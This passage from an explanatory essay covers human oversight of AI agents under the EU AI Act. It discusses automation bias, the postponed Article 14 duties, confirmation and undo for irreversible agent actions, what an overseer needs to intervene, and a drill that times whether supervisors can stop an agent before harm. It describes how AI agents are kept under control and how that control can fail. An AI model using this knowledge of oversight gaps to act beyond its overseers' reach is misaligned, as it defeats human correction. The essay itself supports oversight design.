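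Awareness of automation bias is the easiest of these requirements to satisfy on paper and perhaps the least useful. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" beside every message did not reduce errors, and the drivers in the Volvo study had received instructions and reminders. A provider could therefore show a warning on every screen without making supervisors more likely to catch a mistake.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that screened job applicants would count as high-risk, but the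 refund agents probably would not.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an agent's irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable. Such agents would need confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where technically possible, and limits that the organisation using them can adjust. The interface can display all three, but the underlying software has to enforce them.

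Other conditions for timely intervention depend on the employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates an overseer's capability to intervene from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability includes permission to act, relevant skill, willingness to take responsibility and a correct understanding of the situation. A display can help with that understanding, but a supervisor who expects a reprimand for every delayed refund may not press the pause button even when she sees the problem.

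Article 14 sets no time limit within which a person must be able to stop a system, so a provider could install a working stop button that nobody can reach before the harm occurs. To test whether its supervisors can intervene in time, a firm could have an agent simulate a theft during a normal shift. It could then compare how long the supervisor takes to stop the agent with how long an agent would need to release the parcel in a real theft. If the supervisor is regularly too slow, the firm should hold such parcels automatically until the supervisor approves them.
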